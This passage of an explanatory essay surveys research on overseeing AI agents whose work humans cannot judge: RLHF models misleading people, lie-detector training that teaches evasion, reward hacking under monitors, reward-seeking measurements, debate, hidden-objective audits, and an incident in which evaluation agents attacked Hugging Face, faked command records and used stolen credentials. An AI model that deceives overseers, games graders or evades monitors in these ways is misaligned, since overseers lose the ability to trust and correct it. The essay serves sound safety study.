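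The models trained on substitutes for these people's verdicts. For the reading task, they trained on one of two reward models, which are programs that predict human ratings. One had learned from ratings of similar answers and the other from general chatbot preferences. The programming model earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests. The results of those tests agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another.

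| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, the readers did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so neither group was trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

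Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the texts. The model therefore had little chance of answering correctly, and the reward model judging it could not have distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

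They repeated the training with general preferences, this time supplying the full texts and using a newer model that was allowed to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human tests or retrain the programming model. The code had also cut that model's task descriptions in about a third of cases.

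In a reply included in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that the missing texts are realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article either. That fairly describes many overseers, but Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

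The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after such training. The repeat experiment suggests that whether this happens depends on whether the judge has the information to recognize good work and whether the agent can do good work. The parcel company manager resembles the reward model that wasn't given the text, since she can't read the evidence that would show whether a repair is sound.

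### Training for answers that a weaker model can check

Training can also make work easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The prover got the highest reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in its helpful role, and with an incorrect one in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles, using the known correct answers to correct its mistakes.

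OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also tested whether people benefited, collecting 15,983 judgments from 75 people who had 45 seconds for each solution. When a prover was trained only to get correct answers, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they had before the training. With the helpful prover, their accuracy improved over the rounds and ended about where it had been before any training, even though the prover now solved more problems. So training the prover to satisfy a small model also made its solutions easier for people to check. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, but this result comes from a ten-person pilot study that the researchers consider possibly flawed.

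The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. Training was unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have helped.

The known answers also mattered. In a variant that rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct, the prover's accuracy often fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes usually delayed the fall, but people showed no clear sign of finding the solutions easier to judge.

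Training for checkable solutions limited accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained purely for correct answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for a weaker verifier. The pair answered 56.9% of problems correctly, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model they trained much as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions.

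A solution that is easy to check helps an overseer decide whether the work is good. The overseer learns less from it about the agent's goal, especially if a second model wrote the explanation, because the explanation may not show how the solver reached its answer. The manager also has no known answers with which to train a verifier for her company's software.

### Training with a lie detector

If people can't recognize false statements, developers could have a lie detector flag them. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. When the detector flagged a reply, a simulated expert checked it. Otherwise, a simulated cheap evaluator that preferred lies judged it. An overseer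 might show the same preference when a false report of success sounds better than an honest report of failure.

A truthful reply scored 1 point, a lie that the detector missed scored 2, and a lie that it caught scored −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie scores 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. Lying indiscriminately scores higher than honesty only when the detector catches fewer than a third of lies.

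In practice, the detector had to be much better than that. If it caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained on scores for their own replies were deceptive in more than 85% of them. This suggests they learned which lies the detector would miss. Models trained on a fixed set of paired replies, and so unable to try out their own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The table shows three of the trained models.

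| How the model learned | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| From its own attempts | 95% | 8% |
| From its own attempts | 57% | 93% |
| From fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

Honesty also depended on how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point, which was fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough constraint brought deception close to zero. Cundy points out in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that the detector only influenced the preference labels and never scored the model directly, so even indirect use carries this risk. The experiments used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Cundy and Gleave don't know whether larger models would behave the same way.

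### Monitoring an agent while it learns

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda used monitors more directly. They trained a small model on programming problems it could pass by cheating, and subtracted points whenever a monitor flagged an attempt. The monitors were LLM judges or detectors that read the model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

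A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it prevented cheating. Wong and colleagues compared the real monitors with artificial ones that took the true verdict and reversed it at random in 10% or 30% of cases. The artificial monitors prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors with similar or higher initial accuracy. With 10% random errors, the agent earned 0.8 points on average for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. As in the parcel example, the agent could not learn to exploit the errors because they were random.

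More capable LLM judges also held up better under training, although all the judges had scored about the same before it. The model solved 19.4% of the problems after training with the strongest judge, compared with 12.7% after training with the judge used in most of the experiments.

Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. Larger ones suppressed it more often, but they also gave the model more reason to seek a favorable verdict from the monitor instead of doing the task. With the heaviest penalties from one kind of monitor, the model stopped giving correct answers in 40% of runs.

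Even without a monitor, the model cheated in fewer runs when the problems were easier. It cheated in every run when it could initially solve 20% of the problems, but in only 60% of runs when it could solve 49%. Wong and colleagues suggest that honest work on the easier problems earned enough reward to compete with cheating. This fits Chandna and colleagues' finding that their model improved once it had the texts it needed to answer correctly.

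Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, more sensitive monitors and, for the LLM judge, a more capable model. They tested the combination on medical advice, where the model could earn points by agreeing with a patient's mistake, and on biographies, where it could do so by inventing facts. In both tasks, the improved judge removed the extra cheating that training had caused. The improved internal detector did the same for medical advice but reduced invented facts in biographies by only 9 percentage points.

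Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the monitor used in training. But the separate monitor may share the other's weaknesses. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

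## What can an overseer without the skill do to find out?

The manager at the parcel company can't learn to program before she has to accept or reject the repair. The five passing tests fit either of the agent's possible goals, so she needs a situation where the two goals lead to different actions and she can see the difference without ranking the agent's edits.

### Putting the goals in conflict

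Robots face a simpler version of her problem. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, point out that most methods for inferring goals, including Ramírez and Geffner's, assume the observer has nothing else to do and can watch continuously without using any resources. In their example, a household robot has to clean the bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen and open whichever of two doors a person is about to leave by. It can see the person only from certain places.

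The robot's planning program treats looking at the person as an action with a penalty, like cleaning or fetching. Naming the person's goal is also an action, with a penalty for being wrong. The program looks for the way to do everything with the lowest total penalty, so the robot should go and look only when the information is worth the trip. By the same reasoning, the manager should not spend even a minute running the five tests again. This method still requires knowing how the person would walk to each door, and the robot can't change where the person is, whereas the manager can change the agent's situation.

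For example, she could tell the agent that the tests no longer count. An agent whose goal is correct charges should carry on as before, while one whose goal is to satisfy whatever determines its score should turn to something else. But a capable agent may recognize this as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

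The researchers therefore changed what models believed instead of telling them anything during the task. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work, usually during training. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals. In some of these, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. The documents never described how an AI system behaved, so neither copy had an example to imitate.

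The copies then wrote programs, and the researchers counted how often each style appeared. They also tested two other style choices, and in all three neither option is more correct. An overseer can therefore see whose preference the model followed without knowing whether its programs work.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method with one authority. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style, so it looked as if it was obeying the EU. The method therefore needs two authorities with opposite preferences. When the documents say that the two disagree, the model can't please both.

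They measure the result as a gap between the two copies:

gap = ln(odds of the style if the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't) − ln(odds of the style if their preferences are reversed)

The odds are the share of programs that use the style divided by the share that don't. Odds work better than percentages when a style is already very common or very rare. A rise from 90% to 99% is only nine percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by 11.

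To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps pointed to the right authority for all three. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, possibly because the original model already did. The method also worked on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing tests. On one choice of style, one cheating model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 before.

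They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader's influence grew over the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main kinds of task and uncertain on the others.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with odds ratios calculated from these rates.

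| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

An overseer who saw only the second copy of the late version would have found it honest 91% of the time. She could not have known that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

The manager could not run this experiment herself, because it requires retraining the model, but she could ask the agent's developer for the results. Finding no difference could mean that the model doesn't seek reward, or that it failed to recall the documents while it worked, which happened often on some tasks. The method also compares only the authorities that the researchers thought to include. And it can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, since both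 do what the grader rewards.

An overseer also has to repeat such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity evaluation in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. If every run carried the same risk, an overseer who tried three runs would see nothing wrong about half the time, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

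### Letting two experts argue

An overseer who can't find a mistake may still recognize it when someone points it out. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is often assigned the wrong one.

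In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue over the answers to questions about a long text that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. A comparison with less skilled AI debaters suggested that greater skill makes debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. One would hope for this from debate, since a more persuasive liar also faces a more capable opponent.

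Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges had not seen the text being debated. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. The debaters could quote the text, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so judges had some evidence they didn't have to take on trust.

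Unlike the judges in both experiments, who lacked information, the manager lacks ability. A debater could show her the exact line of code that proves its case, and she would not understand it. The honest adviser in the second game of *Deception Chess* had this problem when he could not convince a beginner that a capture was a blunder. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included mathematics, programming and logic tasks, where the judge could see the whole question but was a weaker model. Debate still did better than consultancy, but it reliably improved on letting the judge answer alone only when the judge was missing a text. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

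A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into so many steps that even an honest expert can't find the faulty one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose that one debater break the claim into steps while the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can then win without far more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof requires that the argument not depend on very small changes in those estimates.

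In most of these experiments the researchers told the debaters which side to take, so the outcome wasn't evidence about a debater's own goal. The manager could instead make the agent's goal the subject of the debate. One model would argue that the agent had repaired the fault, and another that it had memorized the tests. If the second model pointed to a list of five charges next to the same five sample parcels, she could recognize this as memorization without knowing how to program.

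### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor with access to the model itself can look for evidence of its goal beyond the work it produces. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much this access helps. They trained a model on documents about the supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. It also exploited others that it had only encountered in the documents. Its objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when users would not want the result.

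Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only message the model and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to get the model to reveal its objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

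The teams did all of this without needing to be better than the model at its ordinary work. But the training data was unusually revealing, because it included documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. If an agent came to prefer passing tests because doing so earned rewards, there would be no such documents to find.

In later work, AI agents do the auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent identified this model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and don't disclose it when asked. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help an investigating agent that had to decide when to use them and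 how to interpret the results.

Internal evidence has also turned up in models that nobody had deliberately given a hidden objective. Højmark and colleagues describe examples from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its score in training. This is stronger evidence than a sign of awareness because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. An overseer can use such findings without understanding the agent's task, but she has to trust whoever interprets the internals.

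### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents write down their reasoning as they work, and a reader may be able to follow a plan they couldn't carry out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the break-in at Hugging Face, is the largest published attempt to establish agents' motives this way.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the specified way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

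Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. This counts against the obvious explanation that they wanted to steal answers, which datasets hosted on Hugging Face might have contained. They did not just submit the flags they could generate, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They still did not know how the scorer worked.

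The agents' belief was false. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Someone who assumed the agents knew this would have struggled to explain the attack. As in Dennett's account, the investigators had to work out the agents' beliefs and goals together, and they relied mainly on the agents' written reasoning for both.

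To measure how common each motive was, they had AI analysis agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
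| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to pick one main motive, they picked understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR thinks these two motives are often hard to separate, since an agent might want the records to learn about the scoring. So the main finding is a matter of degree, and nearly all of these agents were also interested in solutions or records.

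The agents also weren't pursuing only their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt but give the others information. One agent with plenty of budget left reasoned that its chances were already close to zero and that sacrificing itself was rational.

The attribution rests on about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they could have read only a small part themselves, and they did not have time to check the motive labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not plainly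 describe this as deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

There is some reason to think the written reasoning was candid. The agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked commands, all apparently small tests. But the agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, and seem to have assumed the scorer would not read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If so, the evidence was good partly because nobody had rewarded or punished the agents for what they wrote in their reasoning.

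The investigators also could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. So they could not, for example, give it a full description of the scorer and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. Such a test would have distinguished the two main motives better than more reading could.

Reasoning can also leave the motive out. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their records but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Investigators can also miss relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic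 then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### Putting the incentive into words

Training changes billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model has learned from the reward. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, instead use the reward to change only the model's written instructions. One model attempts a batch of tasks. A stronger model reads the attempts and their scores, then rewrites the instructions to earn a higher score. If the new version does better on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates for further rewriting, and the version with the best average score is chosen. If cheating raises the score, the chosen instructions may explicitly describe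 how to cheat.

They tried this on three tasks with flawed rewards:

- In a multiple-choice quiz, half of the questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward only by giving that answer.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the model earned the reward for agreeing with users who trusted AI, but not with skeptical ones.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to list possible flaws in its own solution, although admitting flaws could lead the grader to mark it down.

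For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on these tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning and looked at its written reasoning. Among models that cheated often, the optimized instructions described the trick in detail and stated it more consistently than the trained models' reasoning, which usually mentioned it only in passing, if at all. An LLM judge decided whether a text stated the trick. Across this and the other judgments the researchers checked, LLM judges agreed with people on 88% of labels, while two people agreed with each other on 93%.

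Readable instructions are also easy to correct. When another model deleted the parts that recommended cheating, cheating decreased and performance on the intended task improved. However, that model had information about which trick to look for that an overseer might lack.

The comparison favors instructions in one respect, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks that a model can carry out without writing reasoning. In most runs, they also asked the stronger model to look for ways to cheat, though further tests suggest that the advantage remains without this request. Instructions that led to only occasional cheating were less likely to mention the cheating.

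At the parcel company, a programmer could optimize an agent's instructions for passing the five tests and give the result to the manager. If the instructions told the agent to find the expected charges and copy them, she would know that her tests reward the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many attempts as this method, so a developer could use the method to check a reward before training on it. The instructions would show the manager what her tests encourage, but not whether the agent that already did the repair behaved that way.

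### What skilled reviewers concluded

A developer with full access to its models, and the expertise to use that access, can combine many of these methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behavior across many situations. It based this on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, on how Anthropic had trained the current models, and on an assessment of their alignment. One limitation it listed was that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

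Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. As evidence of the models' goals, the report was, in their judgment, "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested. They also were not confident that Anthropic's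 methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.
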